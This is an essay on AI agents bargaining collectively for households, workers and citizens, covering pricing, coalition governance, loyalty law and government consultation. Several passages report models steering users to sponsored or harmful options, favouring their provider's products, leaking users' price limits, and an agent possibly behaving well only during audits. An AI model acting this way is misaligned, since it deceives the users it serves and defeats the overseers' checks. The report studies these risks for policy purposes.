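The last column of the table shows why this could be effective. With a better built-in assistant, the user gets £4 less than with the right to an agent alone and £1 less than when the platform could block the agent. The platform recovers £2 of the £6 it had lost, because it depends less on what the user contributes. This calculation extends the model beyond Zhang and Xu's cases and assumes the total gain stays constant. If the built-in assistant also saved users time, some could still be better off.

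The larger risk for a coalition is that people stop looking for an independent agent. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 households use the broadband company's free assistant, which pays their bills, reports faults and sometimes finds them a small discount. The other 3,000 may be too few to threaten the company, even if they all agree to leave.

A coalition could survive this if households could join it and still keep the company's assistant. The assistant could handle faults and bills, while a separate agent compared suppliers once a year and voted on the coalition's demands. The household could give the separate agent all the information it needs, which is a postcode, current price and contract date. But the arrangement would be fragile if the separate agent depended on the company for anything important. The company could also offer a discount to assistant users who stay with it, which would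 make the free assistant a less obvious form of the divide-and-conquer offer.

### When members no longer share a complaint

Every household in the broadband example pays £40, so all of them gain from a lower price. A company that knows its customers well can take away that common interest by charging them different amounts.

Suppose the company identifies the 4,000 households that regularly compare suppliers and charges them £33, while the other 6,000 pay £45. Its monthly profit is now £152,000, slightly more than the £150,000 it made when everyone paid £40. If a coalition demands £35 for all, the 4,000 would pay £2 more, so they have no reason to join. Without them, the coalition's threat to leave is less credible, because most of the other households rarely switch. The company's ordinary prices have already divided the group, so it doesn't have to bribe anyone during a dispute.

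The coalition could respond by asking for £5 off each household's current bill. Everyone would gain again, and the company would lose the same £50,000 a month as it would by cutting a single price from £40 to £35. The households that pay £45 might resent this, since their neighbours would still pay £12 less. The coalition would also need a contract that fixed the discount for some time, so that the company couldn't gradually take it back from whoever seemed least likely to leave.

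Price differences between shoppers are hard for one person to see, but they can quickly become a shared complaint, as Instacart's price tests showed. A shopper who saw eggs at $4.79 had no way of knowing that someone else could buy them for $3.99. The differences were exposed only when 437 volunteers checked prices together and found more than one price for about three-quarters of the products they checked. Instacart ended the tests soon after the results came out in December 2025.

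The volunteers won this without a boycott or a negotiation. Publicity was enough, probably because the practice was easy to understand and hard to defend. If the prices varied at random, as Instacart said, no group of shoppers reliably got a better deal, so none had that reason to want the tests to continue. But a company that gave lower prices to students or frequent customers would have the support of some of its customers.

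Personalised pay can divide workers in the same way. The law professor Veena Dubal argued in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that ride-hailing companies can pay drivers different amounts for similar work, using formulas the drivers can't see. Uber says it doesn't adjust offers to an individual driver's behaviour. Even without such adjustments, drivers whose pay changes from trip to trip may find it harder to agree on what raise to demand than factory workers who all earn £15 an hour and can ask for £2 more.

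Drivers can get around this by demanding a rule instead of a rate, such as a minimum share of every fare. That demand makes sense both to someone who earned £12 last hour and to someone who earned £25. Drivers also need evidence that the company is following the rule, which means comparing many drivers' records with what their passengers paid.

Personalisation is therefore most dangerous to a coalition when the company can also stop agents from comparing offers. If the Instacart volunteers had used agents and the company had blocked them, the volunteers could still have recorded the price of eggs by hand. Ten thousand households could also record a broadband bill that changes once a year, but they could hardly keep up with grocery prices that change every hour, and drivers would struggle to record trip offers that vanish in seconds.

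## Who would control the coalitions, and whom could they harm?

A coalition that overcomes a company's resistance can still fail its own members. Ten thousand households that let one negotiator choose their broadband supplier will gain only if the people running it use that power for them. Those people could instead keep the savings or sell their influence to a supplier. Even a coalition that serves its members well may harm small suppliers or other customers in doing so.

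### Who else the agent works for

Suppose a household pays £40 a month for broadband and two companies bid for its business. Company A offers a line at £35 a month. Company B offers the same line at £37 and promises the agent's provider a monthly commission of £3, so the provider earns more if the agent picks company B. The household's bill would still fall, so the household may never learn that it is overpaying by £2 a month.

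Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term *shadow principals* for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may serve while it appears to work only for its user. They expect advertisers to move spending from websites to AI agents as people stop visiting the sites in person.

A provider with a stake in a seller faces the same temptation even without a commission. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that Amazon, which runs both a shop and a shopping agent, doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't (Owens and Law, 2026, *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*). Part of that gap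 may arise because people with long shopping lists are more likely to use the assistant.

American hospitals have faced a similar conflict for decades, because their purchasing groups rely heavily on fees from the suppliers they negotiate with. The fee is usually a percentage of sales, so a group that wins a lower price also cuts its own income. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, compared what hospitals in one metropolitan area paid for pacemakers and safety needles. Those that bought through a group often paid more than those that negotiated alone. The study was a small pilot, and hospitals that chose to negotiate alone may have been unusually good at it.

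Providers can easily steer language models towards a sponsor, even against the user's interests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told 23 models to act as travel assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. Eighteen models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The experiment doesn't show how agents already on sale behave.

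Users may be able to protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten openly available models, which recommended the sponsor 46.9% of the time without this request and 1.0% of the time with it. A coalition could add the request to every member's instructions. But comparison is little help when the whole category is harmful. The same models, told to promote payday lenders, did so to people in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and a table of payday loans would still steer those people towards one.

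A provider might also serve both sides of a deal. If it ran both the households' negotiator and the broadband company's sales agent, it could know that a household would pay up to £55 and that a line costs £25 to supply. It could then settle on any price in between, and it would have reason to favour the broadband company, a single large client that could take all its business elsewhere.

Owens and Law argue that an estate agent cannot represent both buyer and seller. Most American states allow it if both agree, but the agent then can't advise either side on how hard to push the other, which is most of what a coalition wants from a negotiator. Using the same AI model on both sides, as in Project Deal, is less worrying than sharing an agent, provided neither side's instructions reach the other.

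### How one provider could end up with the power

Agranat and Gal warn in *Fueling Concentration* (2025) that buying together could leave most people with the same provider. People who let an agent shop for them also give its provider the power to move their purchases from one seller to another. A provider with more users can threaten to move more sales, so it gets better terms, which attract still more users. Eventually, rivals can't catch up even with better software.

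The provider can then keep the gains. Suppose it gets its users a broadband price of £35 while a rival provider can get £36. It can't charge much more than £1 a month for its service, or users would leave. If the rival shrinks until it can offer only the posted price of £40, the dominant provider can charge nearly £5.

A provider can have this power without a large share of any one market. Agranat and Gal imagine an agent that buys for 20% of the people who want flashlights, 15% of those who want tomatoes and 10% of those who want mugs. None of these shares would normally count as dominance in competition law, but a retailer such as Target sells all three products and could lose a lot of business at once. It's also not clear that the users have done anything wrong, since each chose the agent with the best prices.

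Agranat and Gal offer no data, and the weakest step in their argument is the claim that size brings better terms. American drugstore chains got almost no discount for size alone, while hospitals, which could switch drugs, paid much less. A shopping agent that chooses the shop can redirect thousands of grocery orders without asking anyone, so it resembles a hospital more than a drugstore. Tipping is therefore more likely in groceries than in broadband, where each household would usually have to approve a change of supplier.

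Falling costs make it easier to start a rival. The OECD's index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But a newcomer with a cheap, excellent model starts with no users to bargain for. According to PPC Land, the French competition authority warned in July 2026 that agents could concentrate the digital economy around a few companies unless regulators acted quickly on access to data, whether services work together and which agent users get by default.

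Agranat and Gal want to stop any single agent from accumulating too much buying or selling power, though they admit this would be hard to enforce. One way would be to cap each provider's market share. With a 15% cap, no provider could bargain for more than 1,500 of the ten thousand households, but a provider that reached the limit might turn away its least profitable customers. If the cap also applied to coalitions, none could grow large enough to put pressure on a monopoly supplier. A better rule would cap providers but let several of them bargain through a coalition that none of them owns.

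People must also be able to change provider. *Portability* rules in Europe and Britain let them take the data they have supplied or generated, but generally not the conclusions a company has drawn from it. A household could take its bills but not what its agent had learned about its tastes. Its place in the coalition should be easier to move. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares the right to bring one's own agent with the right to keep a phone number when changing network, and coalition membership could work the same way.

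### Can the law make an agent loyal?

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose agents that run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. These *agent advocates* would preferably use openly available models, so that no company could later change whom they served. Governments would help fund the models and computing power, and competition authorities would stop platforms from blocking the agents. Agent advocates could also help users form coalitions by doing the organising that users now find too much effort.

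Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar accept several objections. A company that builds advocates has the same reasons as any other company to start taking commissions. Many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. Nobody has worked out how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. Running an agent at home removes one route for hidden influence, but a seller can still mislead it with a persuasive product description.

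The law could instead impose a *fiduciary duty*, like the one that requires lawyers and trustees to put their clients' interests first. Genasci Smith and colleagues would place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and run agents, because software has no money to pay compensation. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties and avoid steering users towards their own products or partners against the users' interests. They would also need consent to use data for anything beyond the task and to take certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

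Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure alone would achieve little, because users rarely see the options an agent rejected. They also doubt private lawsuits would be enough. In the commission example, each household loses £24 a year, too little to sue over, while a provider with ten thousand such households collects £360,000.

A bill in the US Senate would create similar duties. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, and it went to the commerce committee. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), users couldn't waive the duties, and providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove them from the register. The June draft would also have barred agents from benefiting themselves in ways that harm the user, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

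Compliance with such a duty may be very hard to check. Goodman points out that providers may not fully control what their agents do, and that no one can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent made a choice. If an agent picks company B, it may have wrongly inferred that the household cares about customer service, or it may have chosen B for the commission. Owens and Law reply that if companies can't ensure that their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to release them.

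An auditor can test whether commissions influence an agent's choices without knowing why the agent made them. It could invent a thousand households with the same needs, pay the provider a commission in half the cases, and see whether the agent's choices change. Wu and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers can measure this kind of steering, but a badly designed audit could miss it. When Maier and colleagues first tried to reproduce that experiment, a technical setting made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7% instead of roughly 65%.

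The auditor would also have to test the finished product, not just the model inside it. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that needed to call an AI service. The model chose Anthropic's service more than 80% of the time inside Anthropic's coding tool, but only 22% of the time without the tool. A dishonest provider could also make its agent behave well only during audits, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions software.

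A coalition has better evidence than an outside auditor. It could compare its members' bills and notice that one provider's customers keep ending up with company B when company A is cheaper.

A strict duty of loyalty could also make coalitions harder to hold together. If the broadband company privately offers a household £10 to drop out, an agent that must put that household first may have to recommend accepting. Warner's draft would let an agent delegate authority to another agent only with the user's express, revocable permission. That protects people from a bad negotiator, but it also lets them withdraw halfway through a boycott. A workable law would let members agree to a penalty for leaving during a dispute, and would require the shared negotiator to treat them all fairly, as a trustee must treat several beneficiaries.

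### Who decides inside the coalition

Even an honest provider can't decide what a coalition should ask for when its members disagree. Suppose the broadband company offers ten thousand households two deals. One takes £4 off every monthly bill. The other takes £6 off for the 6,000 who use little data and adds £3 for the 4,000 who use a lot. The first saves the members £40,000 a month and the second only £24,000, but a majority would vote for the second. The company would also prefer the second deal, because it costs the company less.

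Unions have faced worse versions of this problem. In 1944 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a railway union that excluded Black workers but bargained on their behalf, and had used its bargaining power to negotiate them out of jobs. The court ruled that a union must fairly represent everyone it bargains for, and American unions have had that duty ever since. A coalition could adopt a stricter rule that no deal may leave a member paying more than before without that member's consent. The 4,000 heavy users could then keep their old price.

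People who haven't joined yet are harder to protect. In 2007 the United Auto Workers accepted lower pay for many future workers at the Detroit carmakers, and those workers had no vote. Coalition members could likewise accept a discount that the company recovers by charging later members more.

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that a few leaders end up running any large organisation, because they have the information and ordinary members lack the time. One well-known exception was the American printers' union, where two permanent parties competed for office. Personal agents could help by reading every report and voting on every question. But if 7,000 of the ten thousand households used agents from one provider, that provider could decide any vote by changing a default setting. A coalition should publish how each provider's agents voted and ask people to confirm major decisions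 themselves. It also has to choose carefully who writes the ballot, because the agent that wrote it in Ali's experiment usually blocked deals that would have helped everyone.

Members can also discipline bad leaders by leaving, but departures during a boycott could weaken it. A coalition could therefore let members leave freely between contracts and take their records with them, and withhold deposits only from those who leave during a dispute.

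Member ownership would remove outside shareholders who might want commissions, but the members could still sell the coalition. In the 1990s, many British building societies, mortgage lenders owned by their customers, became ordinary companies after members voted to convert in return for windfall payments. Speculators then opened accounts at other societies in the hope of more windfalls. From 1997, Nationwide, the largest remaining society, required new members to agree to give any windfall to charity. A coalition may need a similar rule in case a large provider offers each household £50 to vote for a takeover.

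### Fake members and captured negotiators

A company could also enrol fake members to learn a coalition's plans, vote for weak demands or quit when a boycott begins. Fake supporters have already appeared in American broadband politics. In 2017 an industry campaign hired contractors to gather public support for repealing rules on internet access. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that more than 8.5 million of the resulting comments were fake, though there was no evidence that the broadband companies had known. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal had submitted another 7.7 million comments under invented names.

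Deposits would make it expensive for a company to break a boycott with fake members. In the earlier coalition of 100 members that needs 60 to hold out, 41 fakes could break the boycott by leaving. With a £25 deposit each, they would forfeit £1,025, more than the £1,000 it would cost the company to give in. Fakes that stayed to spy or vote would lose nothing, so the coalition would still have to check who its members were. A broadband bill is poor proof because the company can print any number of them. A bank record of several months' payments would be better, with one membership per address.

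A human negotiator can also take bribes from the other side. Fiat Chrysler admitted in 2021 that it had made more than $3.5 million in illegal payments to officials of the United Auto Workers, the union it bargained with. Federal investigators uncovered the scheme, which ordinary members had little chance of spotting. An AI negotiator doesn't take bribes, but its provider might, or someone might alter the AI's instructions.

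A coalition could test for leaks by giving its negotiator a false limit. If members would pay at most £36 but the negotiator believes the limit is £38, repeated final offers of exactly £38 from the other side would be suspicious. The negotiator might still not be corrupt, because many honest agents in Liu's tests told the other side their limit. Either way, the coalition would know to replace the negotiator.

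### Small suppliers and their workers

A loyal, well-run coalition can still do harm if its suppliers are weaker than it is. Suppose nine small farms can each supply 1,000 vegetable boxes a week. The farm with the lowest costs spends £6 a box, the next £7, and so on up to £14. Each box is worth £15 to a household, and the market price is £14, so all nine farms sell.

Now a coalition buys for every household and sets one price. It does best at £10, where only the five cheapest farms can cover their costs.

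| | Competitive market | Coalition sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a box | £14 | £10 |
| Boxes sold each week | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Households' weekly gain | £9,000 | £25,000 |
| Farms' weekly profit | £36,000 | £10,000 |

The households gain £16,000 and the farms lose £26,000, so £10,000 of value disappears each week. Economists associate this harm with monopsony. A farm that spends £11 a box might survive by cutting wages by £1 a box, and its workers would then pay for part of the discount.

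Powerful buyers seem to affect their suppliers' workers. The sociologist Nathan Wilmers (2018) found that American companies paid lower wages when they depended more on large buyers, and estimated that this dependence explained about a tenth of wage stagnation outside finance since the 1970s. Those buyers were large companies, and no comparable evidence exists for groups of households.

The broadband company is in a different position from the farms. It charges £15 more than a line costs, so a £5 discount reduces its profit without making it disconnect anyone. A coalition that pushed the price down to £26 could still cause harm, because no company would lay new cables for a return of £1 a month.

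This harm is therefore most likely when suppliers are small, already sell close to cost and have few other customers. A market-share cap makes more sense there than against a powerful seller, which is a reason to set caps market by market. A coalition could also negotiate separately with farms that have higher costs to keep them in business. Lawmakers could also protect suppliers directly. A 2019 EU law bars large buyers from canceling orders for perishable food at short notice or taking more than 30 days to pay for it. Lawmakers wrote it with supermarkets in mind, but the same protections would make sense against a large household coalition.

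### When other customers pay for the discount

A company that gives a coalition a discount may charge everyone else more. Economists call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. But if the company could already profit by charging other customers more, it would have done so, so the effect occurs only if the discount itself makes a higher price profitable.

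A coalition can create that reason by taking the most alert customers out of the ordinary market. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 households compare prices, and all of them would leave if the broadband price rose to £47.50. Only 400 of the other 4,000 would. The company can't tell the two groups apart, so it charges everyone £40. The 6,000 then form a coalition and win a price of £35. The company now knows the remaining customers rarely switch.

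| | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Price for the 6,000 members | £40 | £35 |
| Price for everyone else | £40 | £47.50 |
| Other households that stay | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Company's monthly profit | £150,000 | £141,000 |

The members save £30,000 a month, but the 3,600 outsiders who stay pay £27,000 more. The discount costs the company only £9,000. If the company had to charge everyone the same price, those outsiders would each save £5 a month. The waterbed effect is therefore most likely when a company can charge different prices and outsiders rarely switch.

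Evidence of the effect in real markets is mixed. Genakos and Valletti (2011) studied rules in more than 20 countries that limited what mobile networks could charge other phone companies for connecting calls. Those charges fell by about 10%, and mobile customers' prices rose by about 5%. In their later study of 2002 to 2011, the effect was no longer significant on average. In 2008, Britain's Competition Commission found no convincing evidence that supermarkets' discounts from suppliers had raised prices for smaller shops. Neither case involved a coalition of consumers.

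People without a good agent are the most exposed to harm. Citizens Advice, a British charity, estimated in 2018 that long-standing customers in five markets, including broadband, overpaid by about £4 billion a year. Stocker and Lehr expect people with more technical skill and money to be better at keeping their agents loyal. Others may have a weaker model that bargains badly, or be unable to pay enough for a buying group to want them.

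Regulators can limit this harm by restricting price differences. Since January 2022, British home and motor insurers have not been allowed to charge renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. Such a rule protects people who never switch, but it makes companies less willing to offer discounts to people who do.

A coalition could reduce the harm by admitting people who have no agent. It could contact them by letter or phone, as Ofgem's switching trials did with energy customers, and its shared negotiator would need little more than a copy of their bill. Those households would then get the discount, and the company would have fewer passive customers to recover its cost from.

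## Could agents bargain collectively with a state?

A coalition of citizens can't threaten to leave together, as the broadband households could, because there is no rival tax office to switch to. A state can also fine people who refuse its terms, and it can change the rules during a dispute. The coalition therefore has to find something else the government needs.

*Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) gives two explanations of why people pay tax. One is that the state forces them to, and the other is that they cooperate in return for public services and because they accept the government as legitimate. If the second is largely right, a government has more to lose from annoying its citizens. The table shows what a coalition could do about four things that governments need.

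| What a government needs | What a coalition can lawfully do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Claim every relief and appeal against bills | Refusing to pay is illegal |
| Cooperation | Stop giving voluntary help, such as optional data | The government can make the help compulsory |
| Votes | Promise to support or oppose candidates | Nobody can check how members voted |
| Legitimacy | Petition, protest and publicise complaints | Officials may doubt that the members are real |

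Mass refusal to pay helped end Britain's poll tax in the early 1990s, but some people were jailed for not paying, and few agent providers would want to organise anything similar. People can lawfully withhold their votes, but votes are hard to bargain with. Paying for them is a crime, and because the ballot is secret, a coalition can't check how members voted and so can't use deposits to hold them to a pledge.

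Petition signatures are easier to verify. In November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 (Sanchez, 2026, *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*). Residents' petitions had put most of the measures on the ballot. Sanchez notes that a yes-or-no vote is a poor way to settle details such as noise limits or water use. But a group with enough signatures can offer to drop its measure in return for a negotiated deal.

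In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a privacy law to California's voters, then withdrew it when the legislature passed a similar law. Legislators could still weaken that law by an ordinary vote, so in 2020 he proposed a ballot measure that restricted their power to do so, and voters approved it. He had spent roughly $3 million on the first campaign. Personal agents could make such campaigns cheaper by finding supporters and telling them where to sign, although the supporters would still have to sign themselves.

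### Paying the neighbours

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that agents take over some of the decisions governments now make. The essay builds on Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining cost almost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could agree on compensation without a regulator. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Under the proposal, each agent learns what bothers the person it represents, and how much. Suppose a delivery lorry wants to use a street where 40 households dislike diesel fumes, and each household's agent asks for 10p. The lorry's agent compares the £4 total with the cost of a detour. It pays if the detour would cost £6, but sends the lorry around if the detour would cost £3. An automated account holds the money until the lorry has passed. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach hospital, the agents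 drop the price to zero.

The same method could settle larger disputes. Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents learn that a factory plans to increase its emissions. The residents immediately name a collective price for accepting the increase. The state would still define property rights, enforce these deals in its courts, and ban some activities whatever the price offered, such as making a dangerous pathogen.

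Nobody runs such a system yet. The closest existing practice may be in British onshore wind, where developers commonly pay nearby communities £5,000 a year per megawatt of capacity. But this rate is standard and doesn't reflect what each neighbour would accept.

In most of Krier's examples, residents bargain with a company or with one another, and the state acts as referee. This makes the proposal more practical, because a court can enforce a contract against a lorry company, but it leaves open how citizens would bargain with the state itself.

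### Holdouts, honesty and starting rights

A single homeowner could block a new building by demanding an absurd price. To prevent this, Krier proposes a "bargaining club", in which each owner privately states the least they would accept and software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that because every owner receives the same payment, exaggerating gains an owner nothing and might lose the deal.

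If every owner has to agree and all are paid the same, a deal can fail even when the developer would pay more than the harm the building does. Suppose five owners would accept £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 and £10,000, so the harm totals £20,000. Satisfying the last owner means paying all five £10,000, or £50,000 altogether, so a developer willing to pay £30,000 gives up. The last owner also sets the price for everyone, and could gain by asking for £12,000 if the developer might pay £60,000. Paying each owner only what they asked for would cut the total to £20,000 if they all asked honestly, but all five would then have a reason to exaggerate.

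Adding more agents won't solve this. In 1990, the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite studied groups in which everyone must consent to a project and only each member knows the least they would accept. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows.

Krier suggests two further remedies. One is to charge people an annual fee on the price they claim. At 2%, an owner who demanded £10,000 would pay £200 a year and one who demanded £1 million would pay £20,000. This discourages bluffing, but it also charges people who truly value their surroundings highly, and a voluntary club can't collect it from someone who refuses to join. The other is to make any group that blocks a project compensate anyone who loses out as a result, such as people who would have lived there. Residents would then have to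 pay to stop a building that they previously had a right to refuse.

Both remedies depend on who holds the right at the start, and so does the effect of unequal wealth. Suppose a night-time delivery route is worth £100 a night to a company. The families on the street would want £150 to put up with the noise but could afford only £60 to stop it. If the families start with a right to quiet, the company won't pay the £150 they want, so the lorries stay away. If the company starts with a right to drive, the families can't pay the £100 it would want, so the lorries come however skilfully the families bargain.

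Krier acknowledges this problem and would start from the rights that existing law provides, leaving democratic politics to change them. Krier also suggests that governments could give poorer people vouchers for agents, much as they pay for public defenders. A voucher would get the families a good negotiator, but they could still afford only £60. Krier's suggestion to settle questions of community character by equal votes instead of money would do more for them. Someone would still have to decide which questions count as community character, and that decision could be as contentious as the building.

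Krier also discusses what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem. A government can't make a fully binding promise because no outside power will enforce it. For example, a council might promise a neighbourhood £100,000 a year for 20 years if it accepts a waste plant, and the next council might stop paying. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make breaking such promises politically damaging. They would make a broken promise obvious, but the plant would already have been built. Residents would be safer if the council put the money in an independent trust before construction began.

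### What happens when everyone writes in

People already use AI to pressure officials, mostly as individuals. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or reputable sources blamed AI for a surge in demand. In 87% of them, people used language models to write text with little effort and usually handled the rest themselves. The collection can't show how much of each surge AI caused, and some surges began before ChatGPT was released.

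Benefit appeals are among the more serious examples. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-written claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win.

Planning offices face similar pressure. A British service called Objector charges £45 to scan a planning application and help residents write objections (The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*). One resident in the Midlands sent more than 500 apparently AI-written emails about a single application, including a 160-page report full of errors (Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*). AI can produce support just as easily. In Sydney, fans of a go-kart track that was at risk of losing its site sent the council 3,682 submissions; the previous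 record was 800 (RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*).

In principle, a coalition could threaten to impose this workload on the state. A writer for Computer Weekly estimated that an agent could research, write and submit a council tax appeal for about 12p. Ten thousand appeals would therefore cost residents about £1,200 and, at £50 an appeal, cost the authorities £500,000. Unlike a tax strike, this could be lawful if each appeal had some merit. But it would delay everyone else's appeals, and the government could change the procedure.

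Governments have already added obstacles in 17% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, made small changes to the service in 15% and introduced AI tools in 25%. Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from submitting to one consultation, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such obstacles to stop most surges, but warn that the obstacles fall hardest on poor and vulnerable people. A £20 appeal fee would matter much more to someone disputing a small benefit payment than to someone disputing a large tax bill.

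Some authorities are instead trying to read more responses. A British government pilot tested a tool called PlanAI on responses to councils' local plans. The tool helped with large volumes, but planning officers still had to check its work (MHCLG Digital, *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis*, 2026).

### Fake support

Officials can't treat the number of messages as a measure of public opinion if many of the supposed senders never wrote. Before today's language models existed, the American telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped broadband companies from blocking or slowing websites. Nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press, and most of the fakes came from the industry campaign and the student described earlier.

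The regulator went ahead with the repeal, but the fake comments probably weren't the reason. American agencies must respond to significant arguments in public comments, but they don't have to follow the majority. A coalition may therefore achieve more by submitting one strong legal argument than by sending a million copies of a weak one.

Local boards may be easier to sway. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against fees meant to shift buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform, while most proposals attract only a handful. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages (GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*).

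Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the emails were fake, and it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The board also had other reasons to reject the fees. Almost 40 local governments opposed them, by the organiser's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that environmental groups have since asked officials to investigate the emails.

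A coalition could help officials by replacing thousands of similar messages with one submission and proof of how many people support it. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues for using AI collectively in this way. mySociety, a British charity, already publishes people's information requests and the replies on its site WhatDoTheyKnow, so that others don't need to ask the same question.

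RadicalxChange, a non-profit that works on democratic reform, would go further and stop rewarding volume. It favours *bridging* tools, which group people by their opinions and identify proposals that several groups support. Ten thousand identical letters would then count as one view. A coalition would have to win over people who usually disagree with it, so a campaign against a new road would gain more from recruiting a few hundred drivers than thousands more cyclists.

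### Can a machine find common ground?

The Habermas Machine, the AI mediator mentioned earlier, was built for this kind of search. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it with more than 5,000 participants in Britain and published the results in 2024. Members of small groups each wrote a private opinion on a public policy question. One language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to run a simulated election and showed the group the winning statement. Members then criticised it, and the models used their criticisms to produce a revised version.

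*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, a modest advantage, and that its revisions took account of dissenting views as well as the majority's. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so a professional might have done better. Still, the machine can draft for many groups at once, which few councils could afford to hire professionals to do.

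*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine also gives participants no information about the subject. A group could agree on a bus route that the council has no money to run. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that treating consensus as the goal may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, never made consensus the goal.

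One answer, suggested by *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), is for the machine to list both what a group agrees on and what remains in dispute, as an agenda for a vote or negotiation. A coalition might learn that all its members want lorries off their street at night but disagree about Saturdays, and instruct its negotiator accordingly.

A larger trial took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Almost 8,000 residents used the online platform Polis to suggest ideas for the area's future or vote on other people's. They cast about a million votes, and AI tools helped to summarise the results. Residents broadly agreed on many points, but local officials remained free to ignore them.

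*Habermolt* (2026) identifies people's time as a different limit. A mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people still have to read drafts, write replies and come back for the next round. The paper proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate instead. That would save time, but people might end up supporting a compromise they had never read. A coalition could let agents work out the draft and ask members to approve the final text.

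### Proof of membership and the risk of surveillance

A coalition has to verify its members' identities to convince officials that they are real, and the resulting list could be used to harm them. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to reveal its members, some of whom had lost jobs or faced violence after being exposed. Besides names, a coalition's records might include the least that each member would accept.

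Krier hopes that agents will give governments detailed, constantly updated information about what citizens want. Officials could use this information to improve a bus timetable, but they could also use it to identify the protesters who would be easiest to satisfy, which would help them use the divide-and-conquer tactics described earlier. If a government knew that 2,000 of the 10,000 residents near a planned waste plant cared mainly about lorries, it could reroute the lorries and leave the other 8,000 to oppose the plant without them.

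Cryptography could reduce this risk. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a person can prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If every registered resident had a digital credential, each member's agent could prove that it held a valid one not yet used for this petition, without showing whose it was. The council would learn that 6,000 different residents had signed, but not their names. However, the issuer, which in most countries would be the state, could refuse credentials to people it disliked.

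States could gain similar power by running or licensing the agents. Krier's vouchers would help poorer people take part, but the government would then be paying for the agents that negotiate against it. Public defenders show that this can work, since the government pays them to oppose its own prosecutors. They owe their clients professional duties that courts enforce, and a state-funded agent would need comparable protection. Licensing carries the same risk even if private companies build the agents. The register in Senator Warner's bill, for example, is meant to protect users from disloyal providers, but officials could misuse it by removing a provider whose users had organised against them.

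### If the state needs people less

Advanced AI might eventually weaken all these forms of pressure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments respond to citizens partly because they depend on people's taxes, work and cooperation. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, governments would lose less by ignoring the public. They could also become better at predicting and preventing resistance. Elections might continue but have less influence on what governments do.

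Suppose a general strike stops a tenth of all human work. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers loses about 8% of its revenue while the strike lasts, while one that gets only 20% from them loses about 2%. Even perfect coordination by agents wouldn't make up the difference, because the strikers would have less to withhold.

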